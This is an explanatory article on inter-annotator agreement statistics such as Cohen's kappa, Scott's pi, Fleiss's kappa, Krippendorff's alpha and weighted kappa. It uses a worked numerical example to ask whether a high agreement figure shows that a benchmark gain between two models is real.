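# Using Inter-Annotator Agreement to Judge Whether a Benchmark Gain Is Real

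## What a benchmark gain is and how labels can distort it

Inter-annotator agreement measures how often people who label the same material independently give it the same labels. Researchers who build benchmarks, which are tests for AI systems, use it to show that their labels are reliable. Benchmark results usually reach the public as comparisons in which a new model scored a few points higher than an old one. The new model may really be better, but label errors can also produce a lead, because a model loses a point for correctly answering a wrongly labelled question and gains one for repeating the labeller's mistake. Researchers often cite a high agreement figure to rule out label errors as the cause, but how far the figure supports that conclusion depends on what goes into it.

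### How people's labels become a score

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as a test dataset and metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare models. Each item in the dataset pairs an input, such as a question or a photograph, with the output a model should give, called the reference, ground truth or gold label. The metric turns the model's outputs into a number. When every item has one correct category, the usual metric is accuracy, the share of items on which the model's answer matches the gold label.

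Some gold labels come with the item, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem, but many come from people. The builders of the benchmark write guidelines, recruit annotators (crowd workers, students or experts in the field) and have two or more of them label the same items independently. The annotators will disagree on some items, and the scoring needs one label per item, so somebody has to settle the differences, a step called adjudication.

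In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a benchmark of sentiment in comments on Bangladesh's July uprising, two annotators label each comment. If they agree, their label becomes the gold label. If they disagree, a senior validator reviews the comment, and the hardest cases go to a small panel. Other projects take a majority vote among three or more annotators, or fit a statistical model that gives more weight to annotators who seem more skilled. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, also list projects that settled disputes by discussion and some that dropped the disputed items from the test data. Readers often cannot find out which method a project used. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, reviewed 591 publications that introduced text datasets and found that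 46% of the labelling datasets came with no clear account of adjudication.

Adjudication also means that a published agreement figure may not describe the labels used to score models. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), a benchmark of gaps in the write-ups of research ideas, reports agreement between two annotators before a senior annotator rules on their disagreements, but scores models against the labels after that ruling. An adjudicator who sees only the disagreements also can't correct items on which both annotators made the same mistake. The crisis benchmark partly guards against this, since its builders planted check items at a rate of 2% and retrained annotators whose agreement fell too low.

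People assign gold labels, and some of those labels are wrong. Klie and colleagues cite estimates that 5.8% of labels are wrong in ImageNet, a collection of photographs; 6.1% in the test portion of CoNLL-2003, where models find names in text; and 23.9% in TACRED, where models identify how two things named in a text are related.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 yes/no items, such as whether a short passage supports a claim. Two annotators label every item, and each answers yes on half. They agree on 900 items, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.8. Kappa is the best-known agreement statistic, and it discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance. (The annotation figures follow a case that Beigman Klebanov and Beigman work through; the models below are made up.) Nobody adjudicates the disagreements, and the first annotator's labels serve as gold.

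Against those labels an old model scores 84.0% and a new one 86.5%. The gain, meaning the difference between two models' scores on the same benchmark, is 2.5 points, or 25 items. That is a net figure, and the item-by-item results behind it look like this:

| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model right** | 780 | 60 |
| **Old model wrong** | 85 | 75 |

The models are both right or both wrong on 855 items, so those items add nothing to the gain. The gain comes entirely from the 145 discordant items, which only one model gets right. One model gets 85 of these right and the other gets 60, a difference of 25.

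"Right" in this table means only that the model matched the first annotator, whose labels may be wrong. Correcting a wrong label on a yes/no item where the models gave the same answer changes both scores equally and leaves the gain unchanged. On a discordant item, where the models gave opposite answers, the correction raises one model's score and lowers the other's, so the gain changes by two items, or 0.2 points. If 13 of the 85 items that only the new model got right had wrong labels, and nothing else changed, the old model would be ahead by one item. The annotators disagreed on far more items than that, 100 in total. The wrong labels could equally be among the 60 items that only the old model got right, in which case the new model's true lead is larger than 2.5 points.

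### What can move a gain besides a better model

Even if the two models are equally good at judging whether a passage supports a claim, the new one could score higher for reasons unrelated to the labels.

A gain can come from the draw of items. The 1,000 items are a sample from all the passages and claims that the builders might have collected, and another sample might have suited the old model better. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise. Suppose one model gets 50 out of 100 true/false questions right and another gets 52. Even if neither model ever changes an answer, a score near 50 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions from the draw of questions alone, so a lead of two is very weak evidence that the second model is better. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US standards institute, draws a corresponding distinction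 between benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is accuracy across the wider universe of similar questions. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

Chance also affects the models' answers. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same model can answer the same question differently on another run. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, ran each model three times on every benchmark, changing only the random seed. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point between runs, but on one benchmark of only 100 questions the standard deviation reached 4.2 points.

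Wang calls this prediction noise and adds it to the data noise to get a total:

$$\text{total noise} = \operatorname{Var}(\mu_x) + \operatorname{mean}(\sigma_x^2)$$

Here $\mu_x$ is the model's expected mark on question *x*, where each mark is typically 1 or 0, and $\sigma_x^2$ is the variance of its mark on that question from run to run. The data noise, on the left of the plus sign, is the variation in the expected mark from one question to another. The prediction noise, on the right, is the run-to-run variance averaged over the questions. Every mark depends on the correct answer to the question, which Wang takes as given. That is reasonable for Wang's purpose, but it means that a wrong gold label is treated as a feature of the question and adds no uncertainty of its own.

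Yet the labels vary too. Another pair of annotators, or the same pair in another week, would have produced a somewhat different set of gold labels, and both models' scores would have moved with it. This source is easy to leave out. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, follows a scheme that sorts the variance in evaluations into item sampling, run-to-run variation, and structural variance from prompts or scoring methods, with no separate place for human labels. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), a study of how well models choose emojis for sentences, does treat the annotator as a source of variation alongside the item and the system. So does Stanford University's *Reliability*, a chapter of *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Truong and Koyejo (2025), which adds the practical warning that more items do nothing for a benchmark whose trouble is disagreement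 among raters. (Prompt wording can shift scores as well. The worked example holds it fixed.)

Kappa bears only on the labels, not on anything else in this list. It compares two annotators' labels for the same items and uses no model's answers, so it would still be 0.8 whether the new model had gained ten points or lost ten, and rerunning the models would not change it. It also contains no information about how the models would have done on other items. A researcher who defends a gain by citing kappa has therefore not yet addressed the draw of items or the luck of the run. Even on the labels, kappa responds only to differences between the two annotators. An item that both got wrong in the same way counts as an agreement, just like one that both got right.

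### Reliable labels, valid labels and two sorts of error

Labels are reliable if repeated labelling gives the same result, and valid if they capture what they ought to capture. The Stanford University chapter gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but not valid.

Labels can also be reliable without being valid. Suppose the guidelines in the worked example told annotators to answer yes whenever all the main words of the claim appear in the passage. Checking for words is easy, so the annotators would agree on nearly everything and their labels would be reliable. But the labels would not be valid as labels of support, since a passage can contain every word of a claim and deny it. Klie and colleagues treat reliability as necessary but not sufficient for validity. They add that nobody can measure validity directly, so dataset builders use agreement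 as a stand-in.

A whole benchmark can be invalid even when every label is correct. Stanford University's *Validity*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a hypothetical coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site. The rankings stay nearly the same from run to run, but the top models are those trained on the site's content, so their scores reflect memory more than skill, a problem that better annotators would not fix.

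Wrong labels can be random or systematic, and the two kinds affect a gain differently. A random label error is a wrong gold label that occurs independently of either model's answer. For example, the first annotator is tired and marks "no" instead of "yes" on a clear item. A systematic label error follows a pattern that annotators share or that a model can reproduce. For example, both annotators read quickly, miss a "not", and answer "yes" because the claim repeats the passage's wording. A model that relies on shared wording gives the same wrong answer and is marked correct, while a model that accounts for the "not" is marked wrong.

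A slip of the hand will probably show up as a disagreement, because the second annotator is unlikely to slip on the same item. A systematic error, such as missing the word "not", shows up as an agreement if both annotators make it. If only the first annotator makes it, the affected items are among the 100 disagreements, but a model that makes the same error is still scored as correct on them, because the first annotator's labels are the gold labels.

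Beigman Klebanov and Beigman report that Reidsma and Carletta (2008) found that a classifier's measured accuracy is often too high when an annotator over-uses one category, because the classifier is marked correct for over-using the same category. Random label flips often make measured accuracy too low.

### From a high kappa to a real gain

Applied to the worked example, the usual defence of a gain goes like this:

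1. Kappa is 0.8, which is high.
2. Since kappa is high, the gold labels are good.
3. Since the gold labels are good, the gain of 2.5 points is real.

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009) dispute what they describe as the current practice in computational linguistics for deciding whether annotated data are good for benchmarking, which they call the crucial question about such data. In their description, researchers decide from the value of an agreement coefficient such as kappa. If agreement is high, researchers accept the whole data set for training and testing and settle the remaining disagreements by adjudication. If agreement is low, they discard the whole data set as unreliable. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman propose a model of annotation noise as an alternative.

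The habit has continued since their article. Among the publications that Klie and colleagues surveyed, 52% of those involving human annotators reported an agreement figure, mostly to show the quality of a finished dataset and often without interpreting the value. According to *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to choosing agreement metrics, the consistency of human judgments "determines the validity of datasets and evaluations". *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a paper on what language models fail to mention, comes close to the full chain in consecutive passages. It describes a kappa of 0.737 between human annotators as "establishing a reliable ground truth". It then compares models against the human labels, finds that the small GPT-4.1-mini beats GPT-5.2-pro, and draws a conclusion from that result about which abilities the task requires.

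*TripleGrader* (2026), a platform on which several people grade short factual statements for a benchmark, reports kappa but does not use it to decide which statements to include. Its stated reason is that kappa does not show whether a statement is true.

Still, the reasoning has some merit. A high kappa rules out annotators who answered at random, since their kappa would be near zero and their labels would be useless for comparing models. But it may not be enough to show that a gain of 25 items out of 1,000 is real. Each of the three steps in the reasoning needs its own test, starting with the calculation that converts 900 agreements into a kappa of 0.8.

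## Computing agreement between annotators

### Collecting labels to compare

Computing agreement requires some items that at least two people have labelled. In the worked example both annotators labelled all 1,000 items, which is a lot of work. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement statistics, describes an arrangement that takes less work and is typical of the field. One person labels each item, several people label a small subset, and the researchers treat agreement on the subset as a measure of the whole set.

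Agreement on a double-labeled subset is informative about the whole dataset only if the subset resembles the rest. A random draw is the safest choice, because annotators who double-label only short or easy passages will agree more than they would elsewhere. The subset also needs enough items from the rarer categories. Artstein and Poesio cite Klaus Krippendorff, a specialist in the systematic coding of texts, who recommends that each category occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. If both annotators use a category on a share *p* of the items, they will agree on it by chance for about *p*² of the items. An evenly split yes/no task needs only 20 items, but a category that covers 5% of the data needs 2,000.

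The annotators must work separately, from written instructions that stay fixed. Artstein and Poesio list several common ways teams break this rule. Some add to the instructions during labelling, and some let annotators consult each other about hard items. Others use long-standing collaborators, who may agree because they know the project's purpose, and a different team with the same instructions could not reproduce that kind of agreement.

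Researchers should also compute agreement before any discussion or adjudication. Suppose the two annotators in the worked example talked over their 100 disagreements and settled 80 of them. Agreement would rise from 900 items to 980 and kappa from 0.8 to 0.96, but the annotators would be no more likely to agree on the next batch of passages.

Finally, the project should keep every annotator's labels, with a code identifying who gave each one. Many datasets contain only the gold label, which makes agreement impossible to recompute. A tally such as "two yes, one no" is enough to compute some coefficients, but Cohen's kappa also requires knowing which annotator gave each label.

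### Cohen's kappa by hand

The two annotators' labels in the worked example fit in a small table:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| **First annotator: no** | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| **Total** | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Observed agreement is the share of items on the diagonal, (450 + 450) / 1,000 = 0.90.

Chance agreement comes from the totals. Each annotator says yes half the time. If they labelled independently at those rates, they would both say yes on 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of the items and both say no on another 0.25, which makes 0.50 in all. Writing $P_o$ for observed agreement and $P_e$ for chance agreement, kappa is

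$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} = 0.80$$

The numerator is the amount by which agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the largest amount possible. For these annotators, the amounts are 0.40 and 0.50. Kappa is 1 when annotators agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Chance agreement is only a baseline. It can be 0.50 even if the annotators guessed on none of the passages.

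### Scott's pi and the choice of baseline

Several other coefficients have the same form as kappa but a different chance term. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) compares nine coefficients for two annotators and two categories, most of which differ only in the chance term.

For Cohen's kappa, chance agreement depends on each annotator's own category rates. For Scott's pi, an older coefficient, it depends on one set of rates for both annotators together:

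$$P_e^{\kappa} = \sum_k p_{1k}\,p_{2k} \qquad\qquad P_e^{\pi} = \sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,2}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items that the first and second annotators put in category *k*, and $\bar{p}_k$ is the average of the two. In the worked example, both annotators say yes on half of the items, so pi is also 0.80.

Kappa and pi differ when the annotators use the categories at different rates. In an example from Artstein and Poesio, two people sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information. One labels 30 as statements, the other labels 40, and they agree on 70 utterances. Kappa uses each annotator's own rates, so chance agreement is 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.54, and kappa is 0.348. Pi uses the average rates, 0.35 and 0.65, so chance agreement is 0.35² + 0.65² = 0.545, and pi is 0.341. Kappa is never lower than pi on the same data.

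Some writers object that kappa rewards annotators for having different habits, but Artstein and Poesio reply that kappa and pi measure different things. They compare the annotators to two stock analysts, one who tends to say "buy" and one who tends to say "sell". These analysts will agree less often than two like-minded ones would, so their advice is less reproducible, and pi reflects that. But when they do agree, their advice deserves more trust, and kappa gives them some credit for this. Pi is the better choice if the agreement figure has to represent annotators in general, as it does when other people label the rest of the benchmark. In practice the difference rarely matters much.

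The gap between kappa and pi can be small even when the disagreements are lopsided. Suppose that, of the 100 disagreements in the worked example, the second annotator had said yes and the first no in 90, and the reverse in 10, instead of 50 each way. If the first annotator still said yes 500 times, kappa would remain 0.80 and pi would fall only to 0.799. Yet the second annotator would clearly have a laxer idea of "support", which anyone judging a gain would want to know. The four counts in the table show this difference, so a project should publish them along with the coefficient.

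### Three or more annotators, and missing labels

With three annotators, an item can be partly agreed. Fleiss's kappa deals with this by counting pairs. If two annotators say yes and one says no, one of the three possible pairs agrees, so the item scores 1/3. For *N* items with *m* labels each, where $n_{ik}$ is the number of annotators who put item *i* in category *k*, the observed agreement is the average of these scores:

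$$P_o = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \sum_k \frac{n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{m(m-1)} \qquad\qquad P_e = \sum_k \bar{p}_k^{\,2}$$

The rest of the calculation is the same as before. The chance term uses category rates pooled across all annotators, so Fleiss's kappa extends Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa, despite its name. When a paper reports "kappa" for three annotators, the figure may be Fleiss's kappa or Light's kappa, which is the average of Cohen's kappas over all pairs of annotators, so the paper should specify which.

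Suppose a third annotator joins the worked example. All three agree on 850 items and split two to one on the other 150. Observed agreement is 0.85 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 0.90. If yes and no remain equally common, Fleiss's kappa is 0.80, the same as for two annotators, even though the share of items with some disagreement has risen from 10% to 15%.

Fleiss's kappa needs the same number of labels for every item, though the labels can come from different people. Crowd workers skip items and drop out, so real data often have gaps. Krippendorff's alpha allows for them. It uses disagreement in place of agreement:

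$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$$D_o = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{1}{m_i-1}\sum_{a,b} n_{ia}\,n_{ib}\,d_{ab} \qquad\qquad D_e = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{a,b} n_a\,n_b\,d_{ab}$$

Item *i* has $m_i$ labels. Items with fewer than two labels are excluded because they have no pair of labels to compare. Across the remaining items, *n* is the total number of labels and $n_a$ is the number in category *a*. The distance $d_{ab}$ expresses how serious it is to confuse category *a* with category *b*. For unordered categories, it is 0 when the labels match and 1 when they differ.

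In the worked example, the observed disagreement is 0.10 and the expected disagreement is 0.50025, so alpha is 0.8001. The expected disagreement is 0.00025 above 0.5 because of a correction for sample size, which vanishes as the data grow. *Counting on Consensus* describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two annotators label everything, but the formulas in Tian and colleagues show that it approaches Scott's pi. On the 100 utterances above, alpha is 0.344, between kappa and pi. With the same proportions and 10,000 utterances, it would be 0.341, matching pi.

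Missing labels can distort Fleiss's kappa much more than alpha. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, simulated annotations with a known level of agreement and then deleted labels at random. To compute kappa, they had to discard every item with a gap. When half of the labels were missing, kappa was off by more than 20% in all three scenarios, while alpha was off by less than 1%. With a tenth of the labels missing, both coefficients were accurate. The simulation covers only random gaps. If annotators skip the items they find hard, alpha will probably be too high as well, because they would have disagreed on those items.

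### Ordered categories

The calculations so far count every disagreement equally. That seems too harsh for a rating scale, where two annotators who choose neighbouring ratings have nearly agreed.

Suppose the builders had asked how far each passage supports the claim, with three possible answers, and two annotators had rated 100 passages:

| | Second: none | Second: partial | Second: full | Total |
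|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: none** | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| **First: partial** | 6 | 10 | 4 | 20 |
| **First: full** | 2 | 4 | 34 | 40 |
| **Total** | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 76 passages. Chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.36, so ordinary kappa is 0.40 / 0.64 = 0.625.

Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives each kind of disagreement a weight $w_{ab}$:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,o_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,p_{1a}\,p_{2b}}$$

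Here $o_{ab}$ is the share of items that the first annotator put in category *a* and the second in category *b*. With linear weights, a disagreement of one step counts 0.5 and a disagreement of two steps counts 1. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Twenty passages are one step apart and four are two steps apart, so the observed disagreement is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.14.
2. By chance, 32% of passages would be one step apart (four cells of 0.4 × 0.2) and 32% would be two steps apart (two cells of 0.4 × 0.4). The expected disagreement is 0.32 × 0.5 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.48.
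3. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.14 / 0.48 = 0.708.

Quadratic weights are the other common choice. They square the distance, so one step counts 0.25 and two steps still count 1. Observed disagreement becomes 0.09 and expected disagreement becomes 0.40, so weighted kappa rises to 0.775.

The same labels have produced values of 0.625, 0.708 and 0.775, so a weighted kappa means little unless the paper reports the weights. Researchers should also choose the weights before seeing the labels. Artstein and Poesio favour weighted coefficients for many tasks but concede that their values are harder to interpret.

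When agreement is used to judge a gain, the weights should match how the benchmark scores answers. If a model earns a point only for giving the exact gold step, a correct model loses the whole point when the gold label is one step off, so the unweighted 0.625 is the relevant figure. Weights make sense when the metric gives partial credit for near misses.

### Which coefficient to use

| Coefficient | Rates behind the chance term | Annotators | Missing labels | Ordered categories |
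|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own | Two | Item drops out | No |
| Scott's pi | All annotators together | Two | Item drops out | No |
| Fleiss's kappa | All annotators together | Two or more, same number per item | Item drops out | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | All annotators together | Two or more | Item stays if it has two labels | Yes, through the distance |
| Weighted kappa | Each annotator's own | Two | Item drops out | Yes, through the weights |

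For two annotators who both labelled everything with unordered categories, Cohen's kappa is fine, and readers will recognise it. Scott's pi is slightly better if the two stand in for a larger group. For three or more annotators with complete data, Fleiss's kappa and alpha give practically the same answer. If labels are missing, use alpha. For ordered categories, use weighted kappa with two annotators and alpha with more. A project that wants a single coefficient for all its tasks can use alpha throughout. (PABAK and Gwet's AC1 change the chance term again, to cope with data in which one category is far more common than the others.)

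A paper should report the observed agreement alongside whichever coefficient it uses. Given a kappa of 0.8, a reader can't work out that the annotators agreed on 900 of 1,000 items without also knowing how often each annotator said yes.

### How precise the figure is

In the worked example, both annotators labelled the whole benchmark and disagreed 100 times, so this count is exact. Using it to estimate disagreement on other items, such as the part of a benchmark that only one person labelled, introduces uncertainty.

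A simple formula for the standard error of kappa, which appears for instance in *Modified T2 Statistics for Improved Detection of Aided Cortical Auditory Evoked Potentials*, a study of hearing tests in infants, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{P_o(1-P_o)}{n(1-P_e)^2}}$$

where *n* is now the number of items with two labels. With 1,000 items this is √(0.09 / 250) ≈ 0.019, and the 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 0.76 to 0.84. The formula leaves out the uncertainty in the chance term. Tian and colleagues give a longer one that includes it, and here the result is the same because the categories are balanced.

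With 100 double-labelled items, the standard error is 0.06, so a measured kappa of 0.8 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.68 to 0.92. On a balanced yes/no task, these limits correspond to agreement on 84% and 96% of items, or between 160 and 40 disagreements on a 1,000-item benchmark. That range spans 120 items, nearly five times the new model's 25-item lead in the worked example.

Researchers can work out in advance how many items to label twice. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CATEKAPPA*, a software package for planning and analysing agreement studies, give a formula for this. For a balanced yes/no task with two annotators it becomes

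$$n \ge \frac{\left(z_a\sqrt{1-\kappa_0^2} + z_b\sqrt{1-\kappa_1^2}\right)^2}{(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)^2}$$

Here $\kappa_0$ is the value the researchers want to rule out and $\kappa_1$ is the value they expect. The normal quantiles $z_a$ and $z_b$ set the risk of a false positive (1.645 for a 5% risk) and of a miss (0.842 for a 20% risk). If the true kappa is 0.8, the researchers need about 280 items for an 80% chance of showing, at the 5% level, that it is above 0.7. The formula is a large-sample approximation, and Zheng and colleagues warn against trusting it below about 50 items.

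Many papers instead test whether kappa is above zero. This is almost always true and shows very little, and Cohen called such a result trivial. For example, on 1,000 balanced items, a kappa of 0.2 is more than six standard errors above zero, even though the annotators disagree on 400 of the items.

A bootstrap over whole items is the best general choice for computing the interval. From *n* double-labelled items, the researcher draws *n* at random with replacement, keeping each item's labels together, and recomputes the coefficient, including the chance term. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, which covered 81 combinations of sample size, number of annotators, number of categories and strength of agreement, these intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time for both Fleiss's kappa and alpha.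 The usual formula-based interval for Fleiss's kappa did much worse, even with 1,000 items. Its standard error is suitable only for testing whether agreement is zero.

The usual bootstrap for Krippendorff's alpha, which some widely used software implements, recomputes the observed disagreement but holds the expected disagreement fixed. Hughes (2022), in *Toward improved inference for Krippendorff's Alpha agreement coefficient*, points out that alpha depends on a ratio of these two estimates, so holding one fixed makes the interval too narrow. In a test with 100 items, Zapf and colleagues found that such nominally 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

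Any bootstrap works poorly on very small samples. In Hughes's simulations with 16 items or fewer, even the corrected version gave intervals that were too narrow, because the resampled data contained so many duplicates. Hughes recommends a jackknife, which leaves out one item at a time and measures how much the coefficient changes. In a textbook dataset of 12 items and four annotators, removing the one item that all four annotators labeled differently raises alpha from 0.743 to 0.857.

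A reasonable rule is to bootstrap whole items when there are a hundred or more and to use Hughes's jackknife when there are only a few dozen. Both methods keep the annotators fixed, so neither interval reflects how much agreement would vary with different annotators.

### Agreement with one's own earlier labels

Two annotators may disagree because they hold different views or because one of them made a mistake. Having the same person label the same items again later can help show which. Agreement between the two passes is calculated in the same way as agreement between two annotators.

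Few researchers report self-agreement. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that did. In most of these, annotators relabelled the items within the same session, when they may remember their earlier answers. Two of the papers compared different intervals, and in both, consistency fell as the interval grew.

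Abercrombie and colleagues then ran their own experiment, with a gap of two weeks. They took 50 items from each of four English datasets and recruited crowd workers in the United States whose first language was English. Thirty people began and 16 completed both rounds of all four tasks. The average results were:

| Task | Same label as another annotator | Same label as two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|
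| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Is the sentiment positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Does one sentence entail or contradict another? | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Does a word or phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| **All tasks** | **66.7%** | **74.2%** |

Annotators changed their own answers about a quarter of the time. Even the most consistent annotator repeated only 81.5% of their labels, and the least consistent repeated 67.5%, so a few careless workers don't explain the result. Agreement was even lower after correction for chance, with an average kappa of 0.23 for self-agreement and 0.04 between annotators.

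These rates are not typical of a whole benchmark, because the researchers deliberately chose items on which the original annotators had disagreed. The rates are still useful for judging a gain, because contested items have the most doubtful gold labels. One person's gold label for such an item may depend on the day they gave it.

Annotators' agreement with their own earlier labels varies widely with the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in text, labeling some of it both before and after the main round of work. Alpha between an annotator's two sets of labels averaged 0.44, compared with about 0.32 between different annotators. Self-agreement was 0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts. Some of the changed labels may be improvements, since annotators who learn during the work will revise their early answers. In *Correction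 as Annotation* (2026), a project on the grammar of medieval Latin documents, the sole annotator gave repeated phrases the same analysis more than 99% of the time. The documents are full of stock formulas, and the paper treats these figures as an upper limit for the rest of the text. The figures also don't show whether a second expert would have made the same choices.

Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use the two kinds of agreement together to explain why annotators disagree. If annotators differ from each other but stick to their own answers, the item is probably a matter of opinion. If they also change their own answers, it is probably ambiguous or difficult. This is plausible, but their test did not confirm it. Two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and neither kind of agreement differed significantly between these groups. The test was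 weak, however, because the two researchers agreed poorly with each other on how to sort the items.

Self-agreement can still help to separate disagreements caused by slips from those caused by consistent differences in reading. Suppose the first annotator in the worked example labelled all 1,000 passages again a month later and gave the same answer on 980. If the second annotator was equally consistent, slips would account for roughly 20 of their 100 disagreements. The other 80 or so would be passages that the two consistently read differently, and asking them to work more carefully would not change those.

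## Reading the number: thresholds and skewed categories

People who defend the 2.5-point gain usually start by calling a kappa of 0.8 high. Researchers generally justify that label by citing a published scale, so it matters who set the scale and for what purpose.

### Where the thresholds come from

The most familiar scale for interpreting kappa comes from Landis and Koch (1977), *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. In their example, two neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, sorted patient records into four classes, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or absent. They chose the same class for only 43% of the 149 Winnipeg patients and 48% of the 69 New Orleans patients, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

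To describe kappa values consistently, Landis and Koch labelled ranges of them: below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. They gave no derivation for these divisions, which they called "clearly arbitrary" and offered as benchmarks for discussing their example of neurologists' diagnoses. They also didn't say what value was good enough, although Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, report that journals typically expect at least 0.6 and cite this scale as the source.

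Krippendorff's threshold of 0.8 is better justified. Reidsma and Carletta (2008) dispute the rule in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* and trace it to a remark in his 1980 textbook on content analysis. He wrote that correlations between hand-coded variables "tend to be insignificant" if reliability is below 0.8, because disagreement between coders weakens the observed correlation. Under Charles Spearman's 1904 formula, the observed correlation equals the true one times the square root of the product of the two variables' reliabilities. A true correlation of 0.5 therefore shows up as 0.4 when both reliabilities are 0.8, and as 0.25 when both are 0.5. Krippendorff allowed tentative conclusions when reliability was between 0.667 and 0.8. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004) report in *The Kappa Statistic* that he considered the scale only a plausible standard that had emerged from his and his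 colleagues' work.

Carletta (1996), in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, introduced Krippendorff's cut-offs to language research. Dialogue researchers were then reporting agreement in four incompatible ways, none of which allowed for chance. Carletta proposed kappa as a common measure and repeated Krippendorff's caveat that the acceptable level depends entirely on how the coding will be used. Carletta added that dialogue might be inherently harder to code than the newspaper articles used in content analysis, and left open whether the field could reach such levels. Researchers took up the cut-offs more readily than the caveats, and eight years later Di Eugenio and Glass complained that the scale had been adopted "without question".

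In 2012 McHugh proposed stricter bands for health care, where several people often collect the data for one study. Disagreement among them introduces error, so confidence in the results should depend partly on how much they disagree. *Inter-rater Reliability of 4-Item Arterial Doppler Waveform Classification System*, a study of how consistently people classify blood-flow traces, applies these bands alongside the 1977 ones. The scales disagree about many values:

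| Kappa | Landis and Koch | Krippendorff | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Moderate | Too low | Weak |
| 0.65 | Substantial | Too low | Moderate |
| 0.75 | Substantial | Tentative conclusions only | Moderate |
| 0.80 | Substantial | On the borderline | Strong |
| 0.85 | Almost perfect | Good | Strong |

None of these authors derived a threshold from how well a benchmark separates models. Such a threshold would have to depend on the size of the gain, because labels accurate enough to confirm a ten-point gain may be too noisy to confirm a half-point gain. Craggs and Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, conclude that there are "no magic thresholds" and advise researchers who look for relationships in hand-coded data to demand stronger evidence when agreement is lower. For a benchmark, that means requiring a larger gain when annotators agree less.

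### How a rare category lowers kappa

Even a well-founded threshold would run into another difficulty, which is that kappa depends on how common each category is. In the worked example, each annotator says yes to half of the passages. Suppose instead that each says yes to one in ten:

| | Second annotator: yes | Second annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First annotator: yes** | 50 | 50 | 100 |
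| **First annotator: no** | 50 | 850 | 900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The annotators still agree on 900 passages and disagree on 100. But two people who labelled independently at these rates would both say no on 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the passages and both say yes on 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so chance agreement is 0.82. Kappa becomes

$$\kappa = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Kappa has fallen from 0.80 to 0.44 with no change in observed agreement.

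These annotators may be worse at the task, since 90% agreement is less impressive when nearly every answer is no. A fairer comparison holds their error rate constant. Suppose each annotator mislabels 5% of the passages, at the same rate for yes and no passages, and their errors are independent.

1. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so observed agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, however common the categories are.
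2. If half of the passages truly support their claims, each annotator says yes half the time. Chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is 0.405 / 0.5 = 0.81.
3. If only 5% do, each annotator says yes to 95% of those and to 5% of the rest, which makes 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095. Chance agreement is 0.095² + 0.905² = 0.828, and kappa is 0.077 / 0.172 = 0.45.

For any error rate *e* and any true prevalence *q* of the yes category, the same steps give

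$$\kappa = \frac{q(1-q)(1-2e)^2}{q(1-q)(1-2e)^2 + e(1-e)}$$

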